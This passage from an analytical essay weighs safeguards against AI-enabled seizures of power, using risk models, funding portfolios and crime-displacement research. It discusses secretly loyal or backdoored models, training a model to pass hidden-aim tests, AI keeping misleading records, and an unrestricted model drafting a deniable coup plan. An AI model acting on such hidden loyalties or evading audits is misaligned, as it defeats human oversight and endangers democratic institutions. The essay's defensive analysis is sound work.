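The other objection is that a shared safeguard gives power to whoever runs it. Even with a rule as simple as "follow the law", somebody has to decide what the law requires in unclear cases. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider training AI systems to predict how a special committee would rule and act accordingly. But if AI systems throughout society deferred to the committee, its members could stage a coup. Courts don't have that much power today, because people would ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the right to run the government.

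The alternatives have problems too. An AI that followed the intentions of its model spec's writers would give them too much power, particularly if nobody else could see those intentions in the text. An AI that interpreted the text for itself might act on a technical loophole. The three researchers' most confident advice is to spend a great deal of effort and compute looking for difficult cases in advance, including absurd ones. They also suggest having the AI predict what a committee would say if all its members acted in good faith, which is safer but harder to define.

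Both objections are much weaker if no single person or organisation controls the whole safeguard. One way to divide control is to require several people's approval. An army could keep its existing hierarchy and give each junior officer a small group of robots, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates who might refuse. Several South Korean commanders did refuse orders during the 2024 constitutional crisis. Alternatively, the robots could act as one force but need approval from several officials, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and a possible court veto. AI companies could similarly put different human teams in charge of different stages of training and require more signatures for projects that use a lot of compute.

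How much this helps depends on who the officials are. Suppose three officials must approve an order, and each has a one in ten chance of approving an illegal one. If they decide independently, an illegal order gets through one time in 1,000. If the president appointed all three for their personal loyalty, three officials may be little safer than one. Having different institutions choose the officials therefore matters more than having many officials.

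Control can also be divided among suppliers. If several developers provide military AI, a secret loyalty in one company's systems isn't enough for a coup, and systems from different companies can monitor one another. But this works only if the suppliers don't themselves rely on a common source. For example, five manufacturers that all design their robots with the same company's AI could pass on the same hidden loyalty.

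Logs divide control differently, by letting several institutions see how AI is used without putting any of them in command. This partly answers Hadshar's worry that oversight of AI companies gives more power to the officials who carry it out. Outsiders currently see little of what governments do with AI. Forethought's policy post notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies to keep any data, and that legislatures often lack the access or expertise to investigate. It proposes that US agencies keep comprehensive logs of their AI use, and that these count as federal records. Software would report suspicious behaviour to a congressional committee, or to a body like the secret court that reviews US intelligence surveillance.

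The post argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than officials, because they think out loud and create records as they work. But a secretly loyal system might keep misleading records, so auditors would still need to check the models as well as the logs. Classified work will probably remain the hardest to monitor, and it includes many of the most important uses.

Some divided safeguards take little effort. For example, a developer can compute a digital fingerprint of a finished model and store copies in several secure places. Anyone who later altered the model would then have to alter every copy of the fingerprint to avoid detection. Other safeguards cause delays, and an army that needs four signatures before it can act may lose to a faster opponent. The policy post argues that protecting a democracy achieves little if the country then loses to a foreign rival, so it favours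 safeguards that leave military capability largely intact.

Leaders might also remove shared safeguards that get in their way. The 2025 Forethought report acknowledges that a determined leader could remove many of them, but argues that divided control makes this harder. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own, and ending transparency would hurt other powerful people, who could resist. Leaders would also find it harder to justify removing safeguards that barely reduce productivity. And some people would try to seize power only if an easy chance arose, so they may never try to remove a safeguard that prevents one.

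## The case for blocking single routes even when some people switch

Blocking one route still reduces the risk if some of the people it stops give up, or if those who switch are less likely to succeed by their second choice. Suppose that in each of ten possible futures, one executive would tamper with a company's AI models, with a 30 per cent chance of success. About three of the ten futures would end in a takeover. Now suppose a safeguard makes tampering impossible, so four of the executives give up and the other six try to buy political influence instead, each with a 15 per cent chance of success. The expected number of takeovers falls from three to just under one, even though most of the executives switched.

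### People who act only on an easy opening

Many people who could seize power may never set out to do so. In Forethought's 2025 report, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that such people might act only if they happened to find themselves able to. A chief executive could drift into that position as fewer and fewer other people have access to the company's best models. The researchers argue that safeguards against this drift might prevent most coup attempts, even if a determined leader could remove the safeguards.

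In a footnote, they describe a leader who has not considered a coup and consults an extremely capable model that has no restrictions on what it will help with. The model points out that seizing power would best serve the leader's objectives, and drafts a plan that would let the leader plausibly deny serious wrongdoing. With a restricted model, the leader might never have thought of a coup, and so would have had no reason to look for another route.

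Davidson told 80,000 Hours that military coups have historically been common "when people can get away with it". This is weak support for the argument, because countries where coups are easy differ from stable democracies in many other ways. In episode 46 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025), Davidson expected the heads of AI companies to keep adding to their power in small ways, but thought they might stop short of planting a secret loyalty. The host, Daniel Filan, added that these executives already have comfortable lives, so they would be risking a great deal if there were a one in 20 chance that the AI carrying out the coup would turn on its owner. Davidson was only partly persuaded, because a company that worries little about misaligned AI won't be deterred by that risk.

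The most dangerous people may also be the least opportunistic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a forum essay, suggests that the worst futures may come from fanatics using AI that does exactly what they intend. A fanatic wants power whether or not an opportunity appears, and would look for another route after losing the first. Suppose ten plotters have the same chance of success, but one would do as much harm as the other nine together. A safeguard that deters only those nine would cut the expected number of takeovers by 90 per cent, but the expected harm by only half.

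Some people have an opportunity to seize power because of their job. Chief executives and heads of state have the authority to demand unrestricted models, and the Forethought report warns that employees would find it hard to stop them. Davidson thinks the leaders of autocracies such as Russia and China have in effect already completed the first half of an executive coup.

A safeguard can't remove such openings entirely, but it can require a deliberate step to use them. If two people must approve every use of an unrestricted model, a chief executive who wants to use one alone has to request an exception and give a reason. An opportunist may never ask, and although a fanatic will, the request at least alerts colleagues. It is therefore reasonable to hope that safeguards would prevent "the majority of coup attempts" by leaders who would otherwise have drifted into one, but nobody has measured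 what share of potential power-seekers these leaders make up.

### A worse second choice

People who choose between routes will usually start with the one that suits them best, so blocking it leaves them with one they judged worse. How much worse depends on the obstacles along the new route.

If the legislature stops a president from getting robots that openly obey presidential orders, the president could instead ask a friendly developer to plant a secret loyalty. On AXRP, Davidson said that a real automated army would have hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than identical robots running one model. The hidden loyalty would have to reach enough of those systems. Military contractors might review the designs, and the armed forces would already be looking for tampering by foreign spies. Davidson thought planting the loyalty might turn out to be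 impossible, but that this was hard to predict in advance.

Extra hurdles quickly reduce the chance of success. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up", and sketched a calculation with two uncertain steps at 40 per cent each. The chance of clearing both is about one in six, and a third step of the same difficulty would reduce it to about one in 16. A plotter who switches to a route with one more such hurdle would therefore have less than half the original chance of success.

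Davidson then wondered whether 10 per cent was too low, because a coup could come from a company or from the executive, so perhaps the two risks should be added. Adding them makes sense if different people would attempt each kind of coup. But if the same people would switch between the two, blocking the company route reduces the total risk by less than that route's share.

### Time for others to respond

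A plotter who has to start again gives everyone else time to act. This matters especially in military coups, which depend on surprise. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains why plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. Some call a meeting of senior officers, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects. A small force can win this way against a majority who would have resisted if they had known how many others opposed the coup.

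Delay gives that majority a chance to find out about the plan. Suppose a general plans to use military robots, and a new rule gives command of them to several officers. The general has to approach those officers one at a time, and any of them can warn the others.

Resistance can also come after a seizure of power. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one because dissatisfaction was so widespread. A ruler who could replace uncooperative people with AI would be under less pressure to give up power, so defenders should count mainly on resistance before a takeover.

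A delayed plotter can still succeed. Davidson also cites Venezuela, whose leader won office after leaving prison and became an autocrat. When Filan suggested that AI companies could refuse to sell to countries at high risk of a coup, Davidson worried that this was "a delaying tactic", because China would eventually develop powerful AI and sell it to autocracies that wanted it.

Delay can even help the plotter. Davidson expects that for most of a period of very rapid AI progress, an executive considering secret loyalties would conclude that someone might notice them. Later, superintelligent AI might find a way to hide them. An executive held back for a year by a safeguard could then try again with much better tools. The delay helps defenders if they have a specific task to finish in that year, such as repairing the software in military robots or passing a law on who commands them.

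### More traces and more helpers

Someone who switches routes leaves evidence of both plots. Suppose an executive plants a secret loyalty in a model, loses confidence in the plan and turns to political influence. The altered model still exists, and in Davidson's example, somebody invents a better test five years later, runs it on a stored copy and discovers what the company did. To prevent this, the executive would have to lock away every copy and delete the records of the training data, which could also attract attention.

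Those records make hidden aims easier to find. Forethought cites a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues asked teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. Teams with access to the training data identified it, while a team that could only query the model did not.

Switching routes may also require new accomplices. Davidson thinks the ideal conspiracy inside an AI company would include both the staff who shape a model's final behaviour and the staff who test it for hidden aims. The first group could act without the second if it could read the test code, because it could then train the model to pass. Keeping that code from the people who train the model takes little effort and blocks only a single route, but it forces the plotter to recruit a second team, and any member of that team might reveal the plot.

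Exposure does much less to deter a president who acts in public. Davidson points out that a president can claim a legitimate reason for each step and defeat opponents along the way, so there is no secret to uncover. Exposure also doesn't help much when a plot needs only a few requests to an AI system. Reviewing logs afterwards works best against someone who needs many forbidden answers, but armed robots could cause a catastrophe by obeying a single order.

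AI will probably weaken these limits on switching, because a plotter will need fewer helpers on the second route as well as the first. Building a private army, for example, is now slow and visible, but according to the Forethought report, automated research and manufacturing could make it faster and easier to hide. This is a reason to especially value single-route safeguards that keep people involved, such as requiring separate human teams to control different stages of AI development.

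### Spreading money across several routes

Funders also have to decide what to do when nobody knows which route is most likely. Stead and Hobbs say the mechanisms they describe are not necessarily exhaustive, so even the list of routes may be incomplete. One response is to divide funding among efforts to block several routes.

Suppose a funder has $4 million to spend on blocking two routes. Only one is a real danger, and the funder has no idea which. The first $2 million spent on a route halves its risk, and the second $2 million halves what remains. Spending everything on one route removes 75 per cent of the risk if the guess is right and nothing if it is wrong, an average of 37.5 per cent. Splitting the money evenly removes 50 per cent whichever route is dangerous.

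The split removes more risk on average because early spending on a route achieves more than later spending. If every dollar did the same amount of good, both strategies would do equally well on average, even under uncertainty. In a field with a few dozen researchers, it is plausible that the first competent team on a neglected problem achieves more than the fifth.

Longview Philanthropy's 2026 request for proposals follows this approach. Longview warns that current understanding of the problem will probably prove incomplete and partly wrong, and says it wants to support a wide portfolio. The request's twelve unranked priority areas are split roughly evenly between single-route and shared work.

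| Priority area | Type | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Single-route | Insider control of models |
| Oversight of AI in government | Single-route | Executive misuse |
| Protection against mass surveillance | Single-route | Executive misuse |
| Preventing misuse of autonomous weapons | Single-route | Military automation |
| Political economy | Single-route | Economic dominance |
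| Frontier company policies | Shared | Model access and AI obedience |
| Law-following AI | Shared | AI obedience |
| Building compute in democracies | Shared | Compute |
| Situation monitoring | Shared | Understanding of what is happening |
| AI tools for citizens | Shared | Understanding of what is happening |
| Foundational research | Neither | Knowledge of threats and safeguards |
| Field-building | Neither | Number of people working on the problem |

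This sorting is approximate, and Longview Philanthropy does not use it. Some projects would fit more than one category. Work on secret loyalties, for example, could include tracking how a company uses its compute, which would help against other routes too. Oversight of government AI extends to defence and intelligence, so it could also make a military coup harder.

The call is for work on a specific mechanism by which AI could concentrate power, or on a defence against one. Applicants must explain credibly how their project would help people understand or reduce the risk, but they don't have to estimate how many people would switch to another route. A good proposal on auditing models could therefore succeed without showing that the work would lower the total risk. This is reasonable when nobody has good estimates of switching, but the funder still has to judge how the projects fit together.

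Applications closed on 2 July 2026. By late November, Longview Philanthropy had not named any recipients on its page for the call, so outsiders can't yet tell how much money went to each type of work.

### When a thin spread leaves every route open

Funding a portfolio may leave all twelve defences half-finished. Longview Philanthropy directed more than $50 million in 2025 and supported more than 50 projects, but these covered catastrophic risks in general, including nuclear war. If it put a tenth of that sum towards power concentration and divided it evenly among the twelve areas, each would get a little over $400,000.

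A small budget does little where a safeguard works only once it is nearly complete. Suppose now that the funder with $4 million would achieve nothing by spending $2 million on a route, but would remove three-quarters of that route's risk by spending the full $4 million. Splitting the money evenly between two routes would remove no risk, while spending it all on one would remove 37.5 per cent of the overall risk on average.

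Partial protection may not be enough for military AI. Davidson told AXRP that a coup could succeed with secret control of 10 per cent of an army's AI systems, if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Removing secret loyalties from 80 per cent of the systems could therefore still leave enough for a coup. By contrast, incomplete monitoring of government AI could still catch some abuses and make officials less sure of escaping notice.

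Spreading money thinly across several routes can still make sense when people switch between them. For the chief executive with a 30 per cent chance of success by tampering and 25 per cent by buying influence, modest safeguards that cut both chances by a third would lower the best chance to 20 per cent, while closing the tampering route completely would lower it only to 25 per cent. If the funder closes routes completely, each further block may be worth more than the last, because fewer alternatives remain.

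A funder can also start with a wide range of grants and narrow it later. Longview Philanthropy expected its initial grants to last between six and 18 months, with larger renewals possible for successful projects. It also checks in regularly with grantees and investigates again before renewing a grant. These reviews can show whether an audit finds a loyalty that researchers planted as a test, but not whether an executive considered planting one and decided against it. A funder who relies on them may therefore undervalue safeguards that work by deterrence.

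## How to calculate what a safeguard is worth

The disagreement over single-route safeguards is about a few quantities, such as how good a plotter's second-best route is and how many blocked plotters try again. Small models can show how much each one matters. All the inputs below are invented round numbers, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy to check, so the results are not estimates of how likely anyone is to seize power. "Total risk" means the chance that somebody takes control by any route, and a "point" is one percentage point of that chance.

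### Routes that succeed or fail independently

Suppose each route has its own plotter, who gives up if a safeguard gets in the way. Call the chance of success p₁ on one route, p₂ on the next, and so on. The country stays safe only if every route fails, so with four routes:

total risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

If each of four independent routes has a 5 per cent chance of success, the total risk is 18.5 per cent. Closing one route lowers it to 14.3 per cent. The reduction is 4.3 percentage points rather than 5 because, in a few of the cases where the safeguard stops one plotter, another succeeds anyway.

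Engineers make the same calculation for a machine that stops when any one part breaks. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, explains a measure that Zygmund William Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the reliability of the whole system changes when one part becomes more reliable and the others stay the same. For the route with chance p₁, it equals (1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄), which is 0.857 in this example. That is also the probability that all the other routes fail, in which case the outcome depends on this one. Multiplying 0.857 by this route's 5 per cent chance gives the 4.3 points. A safeguard that only halved that chance would reduce the total risk by 2.1 points.

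Closing one route reduces total risk by much less than that route's own probability of success only when the other routes are likely to succeed. With four routes at 50 per cent each, closing one lowers total risk from 93.75 to 87.5 per cent, a reduction of just 6.25 points. With ten routes at 1 per cent each, closing one lowers total risk by 0.91 points, out of a possible 1. A long list of other routes is therefore a weak argument against closing one, unless several of them are likely to work.

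When routes differ in their chance of success, the most likely one deserves the most attention. Suppose one route has a 20 per cent chance and three others have 5 per cent each. Cutting the first route's chance by one percentage point lowers total risk by 0.86 points, while cutting one of the others by the same amount lowers it by 0.72.

These calculations assume that the routes are independent, and Rausand warns that Birnbaum's formula doesn't work when several parts can fail from the same cause. Davidson warned 80,000 Hours that secretly loyal AI could spread through the economy, the government and the armed forces, which could make it such a cause. As an extreme case, suppose that a single hidden loyalty opens all four routes in five futures out of 100, and that every route is shut in the other 95. Each route still has a 5 per cent chance of success, but the total risk is now 5 per cent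 instead of 18.5. Closing one route wouldn't reduce that risk, because the other three are open in the same five futures, but finding the hidden loyalty would eliminate it.

### When a blocked plotter can choose again

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that one plotter will try to seize power with AI, and that the plotter can choose among four routes. Tampering with AI models would succeed 50 per cent of the time, buying political influence 45 per cent, seizing military robots 30 per cent and building an unbeatable business 10 per cent. The plotter chooses tampering because it is the most likely to succeed, so the total risk is 20 per cent of 50 per cent, or 10 per cent.

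If a safeguard makes tampering impossible, the plotter buys influence instead and total risk falls to 9 per cent. Closing the influence route as well lowers it to 6 per cent, closing the military route lowers it to 2 per cent, and closing the last route removes it. The four blocks reduce the risk by 1, 3, 4 and 2 percentage points in turn. A funder who judged the whole approach by the first block would stop before the second and third, which reduce the risk most.

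Measuring only tampering would give a very different answer, because the risk on that route falls from 10 per cent to zero. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) gives the example of a technology that makes buildings invulnerable to terrorists but is affordable only for those with more than 100 storeys. If attackers move to buildings with 99 storeys, the owners of the tallest buildings are safer but the public is hardly any safer. Bier concludes that separate owners tend to spend too much on this kind of protection, because each counts the danger passed on to the neighbours as a gain. An AI company could likewise report truthfully that it had eliminated its own insider risk, even if most of that risk had moved elsewhere.

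The first block is worth much more if some plotters give up. Let s be the share of blocked plotters who try again. Then:

saving from closing the tampering route = 0.20 × (0.50 − 0.45s)

If everyone tries again, s is 1 and the block reduces the risk by 1 point. If half try again, the reduction is 5.5 points, and if nobody does, it is the full 10. The table extends the calculation to later blocks, assuming that the same share tries again after each one.

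| Share who try again | Close tampering | Then influence | Then military robots | Then business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 2.80 | 3.36 | 2.82 | 1.02 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 3.00 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0% | 10.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Which block reduces the risk most depends on the share of people who switch to another route when one is closed. If everyone switches, later blocks reduce the risk more than earlier ones, so a funder should close either several routes or none. The order reverses as the share falls. If half give up at each block, the first provides most of the reduction and the last adds very little. Past crime, terrorism and coups offer some evidence about the true share.

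### What makes a plotter stop

A fixed share is a simplification, because people are more likely to give up when the remaining routes are unattractive. In one version of Bier's model, attackers could spend their time and money on something else, and strike only if the expected reward is greater than the value of that alternative. Suppose the plotter will act only with at least a 40 per cent chance of success. Closing the tampering route still reduces the risk by just 1 point, because buying influence offers a 45 per cent chance. Closing the influence route too removes the remaining 9 points, because the next best chance, 30 per cent, is below the plotter's minimum. If a more cautious plotter required at least 46 per cent, closing the tampering route alone would be enough.

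This suggests a different kind of safeguard, one that discourages plotters from trying any route. Bier argues that when there are too many valuable targets to defend individually, it may work better to make attacks harder or less attractive, through better intelligence or by giving potential attackers more to gain from peaceful dealings. For AI-enabled power grabs, a credible threat of prosecution might do this, as might a safe retirement for leaders who leave office on time. Either would apply whichever route a plotter preferred. The benefit would be small in a country where hardly anyone would attempt a power grab anyway.

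The calculation also assumes that plotters can see which routes are closed. If they can't, the plotter might try tampering, fail and be in prison before trying anything else, and the same block would save 10 points instead of 1. In Bier's model, though, a defender usually does better by announcing its defences, because attackers who see them may give up or move to a less damaging target. But the model also assumes that a defender can spread protection as thinly as it likes. An airline can't put a fraction of an air marshal on every flight, and Bier thinks it makes sense to keep secret which flights have one. Auditors who could test only some of a company's models for hidden loyalties might also do better to keep their choice secret.

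### The lowest part of the wall

If everyone who is blocked tries again, total risk depends only on the best route still open. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, a term from a 1983 paper by Jack Hirshleifer. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates it with a city wall of uneven height, which protects the city only as well as its lowest part, so raising any other part doesn't help.

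Splitting a budget can therefore reduce risk more when plotters switch routes. Suppose every $1 million takes 5 percentage points off the plotter's chance of success on one route, and the funder has $5 million. Spending it all on tampering reduces that route's chance of success from 50 to 25 per cent, but the plotter switches to buying influence, which has a 45 per cent chance, and total risk falls by only 1 point. The first $1 million achieves that whole reduction by bringing tampering down to 45 per cent. Spending $3 million on tampering and $2 million on influence brings both to 35 per cent and reduces total risk by 3 points.

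Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied a defender who has to divide limited resources among several sites before an attacker chooses where to strike. Powell found that the defender's best plan is to make the attacker's best option as poor as possible, even when the two sides value the sites differently.

Hirshleifer asked how much people would contribute to a shared defence if nobody forced them to. Varian shows that in the weakest-link case, the person with the least to gain relative to the cost sets the level for everybody, because the others gain nothing by contributing more. When costs differ, adding more people makes the system less reliable, since one of them is likely to find the work especially expensive. Different institutions also guard the different routes to concentrated power. An AI company can protect its models, a defence ministry can divide command of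 its robots, and a legislature can restrain the head of government. A grant to the least motivated of these institutions could achieve more than a larger grant to the most motivated.

For the weakest-link case, Varian proposes a legal minimum standard of care, with liability for anyone who falls below it. Making everyone liable for every failure would not generally produce the right amount of effort. If his remedy carries over to AI, holding every developer and government agency to a common minimum would do more than praise or prizes for the best.

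### A safeguard that covers several routes

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, compares a defender who can only guard separate sites with one who can also spend on border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site at once if they succeed. The equivalent choice for AI is between safeguards that block a single route to a power grab and safeguards that work across routes.

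Suppose a shared safeguard cuts the plotter's chance of success by 40 per cent on every route. Tampering remains the best choice, but its chance of success falls from 50 to 30 per cent. Total risk therefore falls from 10 per cent to 6, even though every route stays open and no plotter gives up. Closing the tampering route alone would reduce the risk more than the safeguard does only if fewer than two-thirds of blocked plotters tried another route.

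Now suppose the safeguard misses the military route, perhaps because the army trains its own AI. The plotter has a 30 per cent chance with either tampering or robots, and the saving is still 4 points. The gap starts to matter when the funder strengthens the safeguard, because the plotter's chance can't fall below that of the best route the safeguard misses. If the safeguard cut success by 80 per cent on the routes it covers, tampering would succeed only 10 per cent of the time, but the robots would still offer 30 per cent. The saving would stay at 4 points, whereas with full coverage it would have doubled to 8.

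A safeguard's value also depends on which route it misses. If the 40 per cent safeguard missed political influence, the plotter would have a 45 per cent chance there, and the safeguard would reduce the plotter's overall chance by 1 percentage point instead of 4. Counting the proportion of routes covered would not reveal this, since the safeguard covers three out of four either way. Bier similarly argues that a US programme to screen shipping containers at the ports that sent 80 per cent of them could have achieved very little if attackers were able to use the other ports.

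Blocking a single route can be worthless alone but valuable alongside a shared safeguard. Closing the military route saves nothing if the plotter was going to tamper with models anyway. Once the stronger safeguard has made tampering and influence unattractive, the same block saves 4 points. A funder therefore has reason to decide on the two together, since one who scored each proposal separately would reject the military block and overlook the combination.

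Powell also considers threats that can be deliberate or not, such as disease outbreaks, which may be natural or caused by bioterrorism. Economic dominance may be similar, because it can arise without a plotter. If it has a 4 per cent chance of happening that way, a law that halved that chance would reduce the risk by about 2 percentage points, however readily plotters switch to other routes.

### Several barriers on one route

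So far each route has had a single probability of success, but a plotter usually has to get past several barriers. Suppose an executive's tampering has to get past an audit that misses it 40 per cent of the time and a separate military inspection that misses it 20 per cent of the time. If the two fail independently, the plot gets past both 8 per cent of the time.

Rausand's treatment of backup systems implies that, when two barriers protect the same route and a percentage point costs the same on both, it is better to improve the stronger one. Reducing the audit's failure rate by one percentage point lowers the plot's chance of success by 0.2 points, while the same reduction for the inspection lowers it by 0.4. Across routes, it is better to improve the most poorly defended one, because the plotter will choose it.

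*The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) combines these two situations in one model. The attacker needs to break only one network of targets, so the defender must hold them all. Some networks fail when they lose a single target, and others only when they lose every target. If each route is treated as a network and each barrier as a target, a route with one barrier adds 1 to the paper's measure of the defender's exposure, and a route with two barriers, either of which would stop the plot, adds a half. Giving each of four routes a second barrier therefore cuts the exposure from 4 to 2.

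In this model, if the defender values safety eight times as much as the attacker values success, the attacker stays out half the time when exposure is 4 and three-quarters of the time when it is 2. The exact figures depend on strong assumptions, including that whoever commits more force to a target always wins it. Two real barriers can also share a weakness, such as reliance on the same AI model, in which case the second would add almost nothing.

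### When a safeguard helps another actor

Accounting for Hadshar's worry about shifting risk between actors takes only addition and subtraction. Suppose a company and a government each have a 5 per cent chance of seizing power, and at most one can succeed, so the total risk is 10 per cent. If new oversight powers cut the company's chance to 2 per cent but raise the government's to 7 per cent, the total falls to 9 per cent. The oversight has reduced the risk by 1 percentage point, but evaluating the company alone would give a reduction of 3 points.

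This assumes that both takeovers would be equally bad. If a government takeover would be 50 per cent worse, perhaps because it would be harder to reverse, each percentage point of its probability should count as 1.5. The total expected harm is then 12.5 units both before and after the change, so the oversight has achieved nothing. A switch to a more harmful route can also cancel out a safeguard's benefit. Closing the tampering route reduced the chance of a takeover from 10 to 9 per cent, but if a takeover through political influence would be 20 per cent worse, the expected harm would rise from 10 units to 10.8. Bier warns that protecting one target against terrorism can similarly push attackers towards methods that are harder for them but more lethal.

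Side effects can also make a safeguard more valuable. Davidson told AXRP that many measures against coups, such as monitoring large uses of compute, would also help against misaligned AI. If a measure took 1 point off each risk, a funder who counted only coups would see half its value. Davidson saw the two goals conflicting mainly over whether to merge AI development into one project. He thought that carefully regulating several projects would probably reduce coup risk the most, but that even a well-designed single project could improve on the present situation.

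### Cost

Funders also have to compare how much each safeguard reduces risk with what it costs. Suppose blocking the tampering route costs $2 million and reduces risk by 1 point, while the shared safeguard costs $10 million and reduces it by 4. Blocking the route is then the better buy, at $2 million a point rather than $2.5 million, even though every plotter switches to another route. If half of them gave up instead of switching, blocking the route would reduce risk by 5.5 points, at about $360,000 a point.

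The option that costs less per point may still be the wrong one to buy. A funder with $10 million who bought only the block would reduce the risk by 1 point and have $8 million left, but might find nothing else that worked as well. The shared safeguard would have reduced the risk by 4 points. If every route cost $2 million to close, however, $8 million would remove the entire 10 per cent risk and the shared safeguard would be unnecessary.

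The case for the shared safeguard is therefore strongest when no one can feasibly close one of the better routes. If the influence route had to stay open, closing all three of the others would save only 1 point. The influence route could easily stay open if the plotter is the official who would have to enforce the block.

The cost of each point of risk reduction also depends on which safeguards the funder has already bought. Once the shared safeguard has cut every route's chance of success by 40 per cent, tampering succeeds 30 per cent of the time and influence 27 per cent. Closing the tampering route then lowers the risk by only 0.6 percentage points, at more than $3 million a point.

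### What an overall estimate of risk leaves out

Davidson roughly estimated a 10 per cent chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, and readers may be tempted to put that figure into these formulas. Davidson thought it fairly likely that a few companies would build superintelligent AI, that the government could take considerable control of it if it tried, and that chief executives would use it to gain some extra influence. The two doubtful steps, which Davidson put at 40 per cent, were that someone would do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty before society had effective checks in place, and that the plan would then work.

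Mild disagreement about those guesses can change the total almost threefold. A guess of 30 per cent for each step gives a total of 9 per cent, while 50 per cent for each step gives 25 per cent.

The total risk also depends heavily on whether the company and executive risks should be added together, as Davidson suggested. If each were 10 per cent, the total would be 19 per cent if different people made independent attempts, 20 per cent if the two could not both happen, and perhaps still 10 per cent if the same people chose between the two routes.

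Even an accurate estimate of the total risk, say 10 per cent, doesn't determine how much a safeguard would reduce it. In the example with four routes and one plotter, closing the best route cuts the risk by 1 percentage point if a blocked plotter always tries again, and by 10 points if a blocked plotter never does. If the 10 per cent came from two equally likely, independent routes, closing one would cut it by about 5 points. An overall estimate can't rank safeguards, but it helps in deciding how much to spend on preventing power grabs compared with other dangers, and it sets an upper limit on how much any safeguard can reduce the risk.

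Rausand recommends starting with rough estimates, finding out which inputs affect the result most, and collecting better data on those. In the switching model, halving the 20 per cent chance that a plotter appears halves the value of every safeguard, so their order stays the same. Halving the share of blocked plotters who try again raises the value of closing the tampering route from 1 point to 5.5 and moves it ahead of the shared safeguard.

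## How often blocked people switch: crime, terrorism, coups and elections

Nobody can yet count how many people try again after a safeguard stops them from seizing power with AI, because such power grabs have no track record. But researchers have studied what burglars, hijackers and election-riggers do when something blocks them. There is plenty of evidence on ordinary crime but little on politics, which is the closest comparison to a seizure of power.

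### Burglary and other ordinary crime

Criminologists usually compare three areas before and after a measure to tell whether it prevented crime or only moved it. Suppose a council puts gates across the alleys behind a row of houses, and burglaries there fall from 100 a year to 60. In the surrounding streets they rise from 50 to 60, and in a similar district across town they stay level. The gates have stopped 40 burglaries a year at those houses and apparently moved ten of them to the surrounding streets, a net reduction of 30. Burglaries in the surrounding streets may also fall, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. This can happen because burglars don't know where the gates end, or decide the whole neighbourhood is no longer worth the trouble.

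In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as locks, lighting and cameras to make a crime harder without trying to change the criminal. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, which gave more than 570 checks in total. Two reviewers independently judged whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion of benefits, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1*. They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of the checks and of diffusion in 27 per cent. The Center's guide *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks the results down by what the criminals might have changed.

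| What might change | Number of checks | Signs of displacement | Signs of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Diffusion is more common than displacement only in the row for place. Across the other four rows combined, displacement appears in 28 per cent of checks and diffusion in 17 per cent. Someone plotting to take over a country would change methods or targets rather than location, so the overall figures, in which displacement and diffusion are about equally common, are more reassuring than they should be.

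These percentages also don't give the share of criminals who switch. A check counts as finding displacement whether five burglars in 100 moved or 95 did. Guerette and Bowers had enough data in 13 of the evaluations to compare the crime that moved nearby with the crime prevented, and on average less moved than was prevented. Interviews come closer to measuring the share who switch. Bennett and Wright talked to burglars for their 1984 book *Burglars on Burglary*, and 43 per cent said they would look for another opportunity if something stopped them committing an offence. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

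Later reviews mostly find that crime seldom moves wholesale to somewhere else nearby. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) examined 17 systematic reviews and found no substantial displacement to nearby areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covers 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot, also found that displacement was not common.

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed studies published up to March 2021 in *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*. Of the 69 that tried to measure displacement, 38 found some, and of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion, 30 did. Both rates are far higher than Guerette and Bowers's, probably in part because CREST counted whole studies, and a study that measures displacement in five ways has five chances to find it. CREST also warns that many of the studies can't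 show whether the measure caused the change.

A large experiment in Bogotá gives more reason for doubt. In 2016 the city doubled police patrols and improved municipal services on high-crime streets, and Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, randomly assigned 1,919 streets to test the effects. The 2019 working paper by Blattman and colleagues reports that crime moved nearby, especially property crime, and that the two policies together cannot have cut total crime by more than 2 or 3 per cent. Homicides and rapes may have fallen by about 5 per cent across the city, although the evidence is only suggestive. The researchers suggest that a stronger state presence may deter crimes of passion more easily than calculated ones. If so, the finding counts against single-route safeguards, because a power grab takes a great deal of calculation.

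Studies can also miss displacement altogether. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that offenders may move to a jurisdiction that supplies no data, or take up crimes that victims rarely report. Others may take time to adapt. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield studied alley gates in 2004 and found that burglars who could no longer reach the backs of houses began, after a delay, to break in at the front. An evaluation that stopped after the first few months would have missed the change. Total burglary in the area still fell substantially.

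### Hijackers and metal detectors

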